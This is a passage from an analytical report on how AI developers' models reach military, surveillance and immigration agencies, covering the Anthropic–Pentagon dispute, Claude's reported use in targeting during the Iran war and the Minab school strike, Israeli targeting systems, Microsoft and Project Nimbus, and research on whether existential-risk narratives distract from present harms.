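A second refusal would probably achieve less. Michael said that, quite apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had been mistaken to rely on a single model. It now has several, and could replace one supplier much faster than it replaced Anthropic. Other developers have also seen how much revenue a refusal may cost them. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business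 customers contacted it with worries about the designation.

### Competing readings of the episode

Anthropic's admirers can take the episode as proof that a commitment can bind a company. In their view, its commitment explains why Anthropic held out against a threat of compulsion and the loss of billions of dollars. Giving in would have been easy to excuse, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and so could have accepted the clause and truthfully said that it knew of no abuse.

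That reading does not explain why Anthropic had already given up other restrictions. It loosened its rules for the Pentagon and then, in the autumn of 2025, agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, so the commitments that held were the ones it had chosen to keep. Negotiations continued until at least 4 March. Without seeing the draft that Michael thought was "very close", outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have kept both limits intact in a final deal.

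Critics can reply that the limits were too narrow to matter and that Anthropic defended them only after the Pentagon had built Claude into its systems. The limits were narrow, which explains why the two sides worked together for so long and why so little changed when they parted. The complaint about timing is only half right, because the Pentagon's version of the policy had contained both limits from the start. But Anthropic did let the Pentagon become dependent on it before finding out whether the limits would hold.

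The Pentagon fought hard to remove the limits, which would be odd if they mattered so little. It may have wanted to keep the option of the forbidden uses, or it may have objected to any supplier setting terms. Hegseth's remark about veto power suggests the second reason.

In his own view, a private company had tried to overrule an elected government. The best evidence for this is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, Anthropic was proposing to take part in an operational decision, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later statement that it had never wanted such a role. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a contractor, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company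 did not object.

But a veto requires the power to stop something, and Anthropic could not switch Claude off. It also offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude, and by September it had lost nearly all of its classified work. Fear of a veto also does not explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop dealing with the company altogether, since cancelling Anthropic's own contracts would have ended any influence it had. The charge is most plausible for the period when the Pentagon had no substitute for Claude and so had to take Anthropic's terms seriously. The Pentagon has since solved that problem by buying from several companies, which it could have done without requiring any of them to give up their limits.

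## Civilian harm in war and what can be traced to the developers' models

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces reportedly used Claude in the attack. That morning at least one American missile hit a primary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nobody has shown that Claude picked out the school as a target.

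To trace a death to an AI developer, an investigator has to establish that the army used AI, that the AI was the developer's foundation model, and that its output affected the strike. In Gaza there is considerable testimony that AI contributed to deaths, but the best-known systems were not foundation models. In Iran the army apparently used one, but its effect on any particular strike is unknown.

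### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy

In April 2024 +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation into how the Israeli army chose its targets in Gaza. Relying on anonymous intelligence officers, it reported that an AI system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination.

According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, depending on how many of a militant's characteristics they matched. A high score made someone a potential target, and the list of potential targets reportedly grew to as many as 37,000 people. The dataset Lavender drew on reportedly included some civil defence workers, and software that learns from them may treat a rescuer's habits, such as driving towards explosions, as signs of a militant.

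The Conversation describes two systems used alongside Lavender. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identified buildings to bomb, and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Where's Daddy? monitored the people Lavender had listed and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families. A strike after such an alert could kill a man's children even if Lavender had correctly identified him as a target.

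The army reportedly knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. According to the investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), the officers who reviewed its targets often served only as a "rubber stamp". One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man.

Nobody can calculate a death toll from these figures, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the error rate excludes bystanders. Fortune also could not verify the unnamed officers' claims.

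Israel disputes how much its officers relied on the software. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), its military confirmed using AI but said that the output was advisory and that people still made the key decisions. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. But it told the Guardian that it had no AI system for identifying terrorists, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision, though they differ over whether that decision was a meaningful safeguard.

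None of the three systems was a foundation model, so their error rates are not evidence about Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Khlaaf and other critics treat them as a precedent because the reported failures came largely from how the army used the output. The army had a long list of names, a known error rate and too little time for review, and it could easily use a foundation model under the same conditions. A foundation model might make the review worse, because it can produce a fluent explanation for each name, which a busy officer may find harder to question than a number.

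### Claude and the Maven Smart System

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which grew out of Project Maven.

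The Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March. According to the account of his talk in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system also found the unit best placed to attack each target and suggested how to attack it and with which weapons. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the system proposed targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance as planners prepared for the war.

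It is less clear which of these tasks Claude performed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote that Claude scanned and summarised documents. But New York Times sources quoted by Futurism said that it worked with Maven to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". An investigator would look for different evidence in each case, because Claude might leave out the one sentence that mentions a school when summarising documents, or propose the school as a target when identifying points of interest.

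American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, using the most advanced AI they had ever used in war, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The total reached 5,500 by 11 March and 13,000 after a month.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed that his staff used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that people would always make the final decision to shoot. He did not name Claude. The evidence of Claude's involvement comes mainly from anonymous officials, but several newspapers reported it, and Anthropic cited such reports in its lawsuit against the government. It is therefore reasonable to accept that a developer's foundation model was part of the American targeting system.

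### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was on the same block as a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The missiles hit it as parents were arriving to take their children home. The Washington Post interviewed a father whose two sons, aged seven and eight, died there, though many reports call it a girls' school.

The published death tolls differ. In March The Washington Post, citing Iranian state media, reported that at least 175 people had died. Later reports also cite state media but disagree on its figures. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, gives 168 children and 14 adults, whereas AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 people in all, so one of them has probably applied the figure of 168 to the wrong group.

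*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports two lower counts that nearly match: Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. These are probably the best figures available, but the prosecutor's categories (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to only 155, and AP noted in September that there was still no final accounting.

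The investigations agree much more closely about the cause. The building had once been part of the naval base, but satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of potential targets, and each site has an agency responsible for updating its entry, but nobody had properly updated the entry for this one. A preliminary military inquiry found in March that American forces had probably hit the school because of outdated data. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the database listed the building as a factory and that it was an approved target.

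CNN's later reporting made the mistake look much less innocent. Its sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the software the Pentagon used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

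In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the attack was aimed at the school building and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding that American officers acted with "recklessness" because they had not verified the target, which is not a finding that they knew it was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

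As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its own findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This is consistent with a stale database but makes it harder to blame any one tool.

### Whether a model contributed to the deaths

O'Connor calls the strike an AI-linked miscalculation and writes that media reports attributed it partly to "an over-reliance on AI". Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled and checked the target lists. They think the compound was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades. A former senior defence official gave The Washington Post a similar account. However, the newspaper also learned that planners had added hundreds of locations in the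 last weeks before the attack, and it could not establish whether the school was among them.

If the site had been on the list for years, no language model put it there, but Maven may still have ranked it highly enough for an attack on the first day, or Claude may have summarised a file on the base without mentioning the school. The system's speed may have left analysts less time to check the site. It is also possible that neither program made any difference. The Pentagon's records should show whether anyone asked Claude about the site and what it answered, but the public has not seen them.

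In June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know "exactly how these models were used". The Next Web (2026) also reports that he believed the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a person made the final decision.

He is probably right about the policies, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but allowed decision support. But if he doesn't know how officers used Claude, he must be relying on the Pentagon's assurance that people made the decisions. The limit on autonomous weapons also does little to protect civilians in a case like this, because a person could have approved the strike that killed the children without violating the policy.

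His ignorance is a serious safety problem, even if Claude played no part. After an air crash, the manufacturer normally helps investigators work out whether a component failed, and changes the design if it did. Anthropic can't do this for a strike it can't examine. If Claude did omit the school from a summary, the company has no way to correct the fault, and the model may repeat it for other armed forces.

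### How speed and old data can raise the number of deaths

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but officers did not review them at that rate. Analysts had been preparing the lists for a long time, and reviewers normally recheck targets in the last day or two before an attack. If a proper final check takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets in the two days before the war would require about 42 analysts, each working two 12-hour shifts and doing nothing else. If the army has only 20, it has to shorten the checks, skip some or attack fewer targets.

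There are signs that the analysts in Iran struggled. People familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have been checked recently, given the scale of the operation, and that the amount of data could have overwhelmed the staff. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI had vastly accelerated the "kill chain", the steps from identifying a target to destroying it. However, only some of those steps get faster. A model can read a thousand reports in a minute, but a lawyer deciding whether a clinic is still open needs more time.

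Faster software may also change which targets an army attacks. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, warned in March that a faster war increases the pressure to find more targets. An army that attacks all its best-documented targets in a few weeks will be tempted to approve others on weaker evidence.

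Old data makes these problems worse. Amnesty International argues that AI magnifies the risk of failures like the one in Minab. A program that ranks targets from a database will also rank the obsolete entries, and can bring them to a commander sooner than a clerk would. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it merely copies the way armed forces already work.

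### Deference to a machine's advice

Officers may also trust the software too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments that simulated military decisions. Participants saw images briefly and had to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then gave its own classification, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to kill. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their judgement in most of those cases and became substantially less accurate.

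Suppose an officer correctly identifies 70% of targets when working alone, but defers to the software two times out of three when it disagrees.

- If the software's advice is random, his accuracy falls to about 57%.
- If the software is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to his, his accuracy rises to about 83%.

Whether deference helps or harms therefore depends on how good the software's advice is, and an officer can't know that unless someone has tested the software under similar conditions. Even when deference helps, the officer would do worse than the software alone, which challenges the view that human approval is a safeguard in itself.

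In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that deference to AI varied with experience when they gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Brief training might therefore be worse than none if it gives officers confidence in the software without teaching them how it fails. But neither experiment tested trained targeting officers, who have more practice and may be far more tired.

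The reports from Gaza, of officers approving names in seconds despite a known error rate, fit these findings. The evidence from Minab suggests the opposite problem. If CNN's sources are right, commanders there ignored a warning displayed by the software. In that case, they needed a rule that stopped them from approving a target while a warning about its data was unanswered, and a rule against trusting machines too much would not have helped.

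### Cuts to testing and to the study of civilian harm

An army can reduce these risks by testing systems before using them and studying the effects afterwards. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that the Pentagon had "sharply curtailed" its department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess the risk of civilian harm. Meanwhile, the Pentagon planned to raise spending on the Maven Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original budget.

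Toh and Ayoub also doubt that the Pentagon can get all the data it needs to monitor the systems it buys, because many are proprietary. Their report, published in March, does not show that the cuts caused the strike on the school, whose database entry had been wrong for about a decade. But the cuts make it harder to find other wrong entries, or to learn whether AI is making these mistakes more common.

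The aftermath of Minab suggests how this can happen. An assessment of a strike normally has three stages, and in the last, analysts review all the available intelligence to determine what happened. CNN's sources said that commanders had not ordered this stage by early July, a delay the sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' findings to a handful of officers, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. That is a fair reason to skip the stage, but it doesn't explain why the findings were withheld from commanders who were still at war.

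Lewis thinks that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If the Pentagon checks less, the developers have a weaker case for leaving military decisions to accountable institutions.

### The case that AI could spare civilians

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake in Minab. The school appeared in public sources, including Iranian business listings that Reuters checked. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

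This argument is plausible, and such a check need not take much of analysts' time. Suppose a database lists 10,000 sites, of which 50 have since become schools, clinics or homes. Suppose also that a program that compares recent images with old ones and searches the web catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the others, or 199. Analysts would have to re-examine 244 sites, which at two hours each would take 488 hours. That is a modest addition to the "thousands of hours" that the Israeli military says the two countries spent identifying targets.

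There is less evidence that AI has spared civilians. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. But researchers can count road deaths per mile, and neither the Pentagon nor the developers have published a comparable figure for air strikes. Albergotti himself warns that, with more strikes, automation could lead to deadly errors on a large scale.

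People also made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 an overwhelmed crew on the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. That disaster is a good reason not to assume that removing AI would make war safe, but it is weaker support for the software now in use. According to Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, the main purpose of that software is to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

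Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". A developer could offer a check for schools and clinics without waiting for the Pentagon to request one. To help in a case like Minab, the check would have to block approval of a target until someone had responded to the warning.

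## Sales to surveillance, policing and immigration agencies

Surveillance rarely leaves evidence like the ruins and satellite images that outsiders could examine after the missile strike in Minab. A person may never learn that an agency has searched her phone records or followed her movements. Most of what the public knows about AI in this work comes from government inventories, leaks and the companies' own statements. These sources often identify the company that sold a tool but not the foundation model inside it.

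### How a model reaches an agency

An agency can buy a model directly from its developer, as the Pentagon did in July 2025. It can also rent one through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, or buy software from an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into a larger product. Developers have often relied on cloud providers and integrators because government security and purchasing rules are hard for newcomers to meet. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies that had already mastered these rules had an advantage. Meta relied on such partners the most. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists 14 partners for its Llama models, including Scale AI, which trained a version called Defense Llama to help plan military operations.

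In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud provider, AWS, and Palantir, an integrator that sells software for searching and combining government data. In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the American intelligence agencies, was an early investor in Palantir, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Amazon had already invested in Anthropic, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic used this relationship to get into classified systems.

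Under the partnership, American intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. Anthropic supplied the models, AWS the underlying cloud service, and Palantir the software and a secure environment cleared for information classified up to secret. In its announcement, Palantir said that Claude would find patterns in large amounts of data, speed up document review and help officials make urgent decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities".

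The announcement did not say who could see how the agencies used Claude. An agency can presumably see its own requests, and Palantir may be able to see some of them because it runs the environment. Anthropic does not run the environment, and Judge Lin found that the company could not see requests on the Pentagon's systems. Claude may fail to recognise a forbidden use. If an analyst wants to know who regularly phones a certain mosque, Palantir's software might send Claude only a batch of call records and an instruction to group them by number.

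### Immigration enforcement and policing in the United States

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted more than 200 active uses in January 2026, nearly 37% more than in July 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, had added 25, including three Palantir products.

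Palantir has supplied ICE since 2013, long before today's language models, with systems that the agency has used in workplace raids and other large operations, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*. If Palantir removed every language model from its products, ICE would therefore still have most of what it had in 2020.

Two of the new products contain language models. ICE has used one since May 2025 to process tips from the public. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a category from a fixed list, so that staff can find urgent cases sooner. The other, ELITE, helps officers decide where to look for people to deport. Its language model only extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*.

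The DHS inventory describes only ELITE's AI component, and the whole product does much more. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported that it fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses it to find places where many potential targets might live. Some of the address data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, thinks the DHS inventory significantly understates the product's power.

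A small component can still do harm. If the model takes an address from a ten-year-old warrant, officers may go to the home of a family that has never heard of the man they want. DHS says officers check the addresses first, and on that basis it exempted ELITE from the extra precautions it must take with "high-impact" AI. The government defines AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The exemption fits that wording because an address is not the legal reason for an arrest, but the address still determines which home officers visit. FedScoop found that DHS had exempted 46 of its 205 active AI uses in this way.

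DHS describes the models in both products only as "commercially available large language models", so they could come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or another company. The inventory does list OpenAI's GPT-4, which ICE uses to score job applicants' résumés. According to a New York Times report summarised by techyes, DHS had earlier set up three pilot programmes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, one of them in the ICE division that investigates child exploitation and trafficking.

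The clearest case of harm in this area involves a different kind of AI, an app called Mobile Fortify that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Tech Policy Press cites a case in which the app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid. ICE had been using it for months without finishing an assessment of its effects or creating a way for people to appeal its results. This is the sort of present harm that Gebru and other critics describe, but neither Tech Policy Press nor FedScoop connects the app with a developer's language model.

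Less is known about policing. The Justice Department reported 188 active AI uses for 2025, and law enforcement made up 62% of those it had deployed, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. But the department withheld part of its inventory, and federal inventories do not cover local police forces, which do most American policing.

### Anthropic's refusal and the White House's reaction

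Anthropic's rules prevented some of this work. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for tasks such as surveillance of American citizens. Its policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could use Claude. The report appeared in September 2025, five months before Anthropic refused to drop its surveillance limit for the Pentagon.

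Two senior officials complained to Albergotti that Anthropic was passing moral judgement on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. They suspected that the company enforced its policy selectively, for political reasons, and objected that the policy never defined "domestic surveillance". The refusals also caused practical problems, because in some cases Claude, available through AWS, was the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

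The complaint about vagueness is fair. A contractor could not tell from the policy whether "domestic surveillance" included summarising a suspect's public posts. OpenAI's policy at the time was easier to apply, but it prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that a police force with legal authority could monitor people. There is no public evidence for the suspicion of political bias, and Anthropic declined to comment.

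Albergotti compared Claude to Microsoft Excel, whose buyers don't have to tell Microsoft whether they are counting weapons or pencils. The comparison works for a small spreadsheet but not for a model that reads a million messages and picks out the suspicious ones, because the supplier is then providing the analysis as well as the tool for recording it.

This episode is some of the best evidence that a usage policy can restrain an agency even when the agency gets the developer's model through an integrator. The policy worked because the contractors asked for permission. An agency that already had access to Claude could have tried the same task without asking.

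### Microsoft and the Israeli military's stored phone calls

Microsoft's dealings with Israel show how little a supplier may know about its customer. In May 2025, after criticism from staff and the public, the company said a review had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Three months later, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a very different account.

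Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Azure let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from tens of thousands of suspects. The unit's goal was "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, or about 200 million hours of audio, though outsiders could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza.

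Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions.

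The investigators did not look at the recordings. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft does not open customers' content in such cases, so the investigators relied on the company's own financial records, documents and messages. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access". Microsoft had a rule, a contract that included it and a team responsible for human rights, but it acted only after intelligence officers talked to reporters.

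The practical effect was probably small. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability. Microsoft cites reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* acknowledges that the company still sells the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation.

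In that summary, published in June 2026, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before national security contracts and described a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. EFF, a digital rights group, had joined Amnesty International and others in asking for the investigation's findings. Microsoft did not publish Covington's report or say which AI services the unit had used, so it isn't known whether a foundation model analysed any of the calls.

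### Project Nimbus

Google might not have been able to do what Microsoft did. Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. Google has repeatedly said that its ordinary terms of service apply, which forbid uses that can cause "death, serious harm, or injury".

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an overview of the contract from the Israeli government's website. According to the overview, only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies, and the government "may make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogue. Before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" that Israel could change unilaterally. Google replied that it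 had always been clear about the terms, but it would not discuss the adjusted version, which Israel's finance ministry called confidential.

A later investigation by +972 Magazine and its partners, republished by The Wire, drew on a leaked final version of the contract. It reported that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. If a newspaper found intercepted calls stored on Google's servers, Google apparently could not cut off the customer without breaking the contract.

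Neither investigation shows that Israel has used a Google model for mass surveillance. Google says the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work, and that may well be true of most of Israel's use. But the contract, as reported, would allow such work.

### What "no domestic surveillance" can leave out

Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians applies in every country. The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon cover only Americans or people in the United States, and may protect even them less than the wording implies.

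"Surveillance" has a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 defines "electronic surveillance" mostly by how an agency acquires information, such as by intercepting a private call. An agency that buys a database or copies public posts generally falls outside this definition. It can then use a model to build a profile of everyone in the database and still truthfully say that it is not conducting electronic surveillance.

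Purchased data is the largest gap in the legal limits on surveillance. Many phone apps record where their users go and sell the records to data brokers, who resell them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to records anyone can buy. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE, the Secret Service and Customs and Border Protection had failed to follow privacy rules when buying and using phone location data.

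Agencies also obtain Americans' communications while watching foreigners. If a woman in Ohio phones a cousin in Jordan whom the National Security Agency is monitoring, the agency gets her half of the conversation too. Lawyers call this incidental collection, and a law Congress passed in 2008 allowed it without a warrant for either person. OpenAI's clause against "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance might not stop an analyst from having a model summarise the call, since the woman was never the target.

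A ban on domestic surveillance would not protect people outside the United States, such as the Palestinians whose calls Israel's Unit 8200 recorded. It may also leave out some people inside the country, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 defines "United States person" to cover citizens and permanent residents, but not people on student visas or without legal status. If a developer used this definition in its policy, the policy would not protect most of the people ICE is looking for.

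### What it costs to listen to everyone

Until recently, cost protected people even where the law did not. An agency could store millions of calls, but it had to choose which ones to play. The 200 million hours on Microsoft's servers give an idea of how a language model changes this. Suppose an analyst listens for 2,000 hours a year and costs $50,000, while software that transcribes a call and has a model read the transcript costs ten cents per hour of audio. (The prices are assumptions.)

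- Analysts: 200,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 100,000 years of work, or $5 billion
- Software: 200,000,000 × $0.10 = $20 million

Even if the software cost ten times as much, the total would be $200 million. Many intelligence agencies could afford that, though none would hire 100,000 people to listen to one population's phone calls.

If the software flagged one hour in 100 as suspicious, analysts would still have 2 million hours to check, enough to occupy 1,000 of them for a year. An agency with only 100 analysts would have to ignore most of the flags or act on some without listening to the calls. An arrest could then result from a joke the model missed or a dialect it misheard. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it looked for an excuse in the stored calls. A model that can search every call makes such an excuse much easier to find.

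### Whether companies should set the limits

Police and intelligence agencies can reply that their investigations benefit the public. Some of ICE's investigators look for abused children, and a model that moves an urgent tip to the front of the queue may save one. Several of +972 Magazine's sources insisted that the stored calls had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The claim is plausible, though outsiders cannot check it. But Unit 8200 failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and some critics blame its heavy reliance on technology.

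A developer could let agencies use its AI to sort tips that people chose to send, but forbid them to use it to record a whole population. These uses are very different, and a good case for one use does not justify every other. Anthropic's broad term "domestic surveillance" made the two harder to distinguish.

The officials who criticised Anthropic also have a point about authority. Courts and legislatures are supposed to decide what the police may do, and a company that withdraws a service can end a lawful programme without hearing from the people the programme protected. Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, warns suppliers against such withdrawals and adds that security agencies may stop relying on private companies if sudden cut-offs become common.

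But he doubts that official checks work well enough for suppliers to rely on them. Courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security, and an agency under pressure to prevent the next attack is unlikely to restrain itself. In the United States, a person who doesn't know that an agency bought her location records can hardly challenge the purchase in court. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

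Legislators also lack basic information. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that contractors had supplied most of the AI tools in an earlier DHS inventory, but only 16% of the entries for those tools reported how well the models performed. Congress could require DHS to publish performance results and name the model in each product. Anthropic and OpenAI could then at least find out whether ICE was using their models to read warrants.

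## Whether research and public attention favour future risks over present ones

Congress could have demanded this information from DHS years ago. If the distraction argument is right, one reason it did not is that warnings of extinction distracted legislators and the researchers, reporters and voters who might have pressed them.

An experiment can test part of this by showing people a warning and then asking what worries them, but it can't show why a committee held one hearing instead of another. The evidence on institutions comes from counts of papers and news articles, and from laws.

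### Public opinion and news coverage

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

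Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
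|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distracting them from it. In every group of Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

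Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 favours the critics, and after the correction it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.051). Study 3 did not replicate it. Judging by its P value, Study 3 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give both a nine out of ten, whereas a Senate committee with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, but they based their conclusion on the separate ratings. Their participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, which provides little evidence of how years of coverage affect people, or how a minister responds to hearing the same warning from three chief executives.

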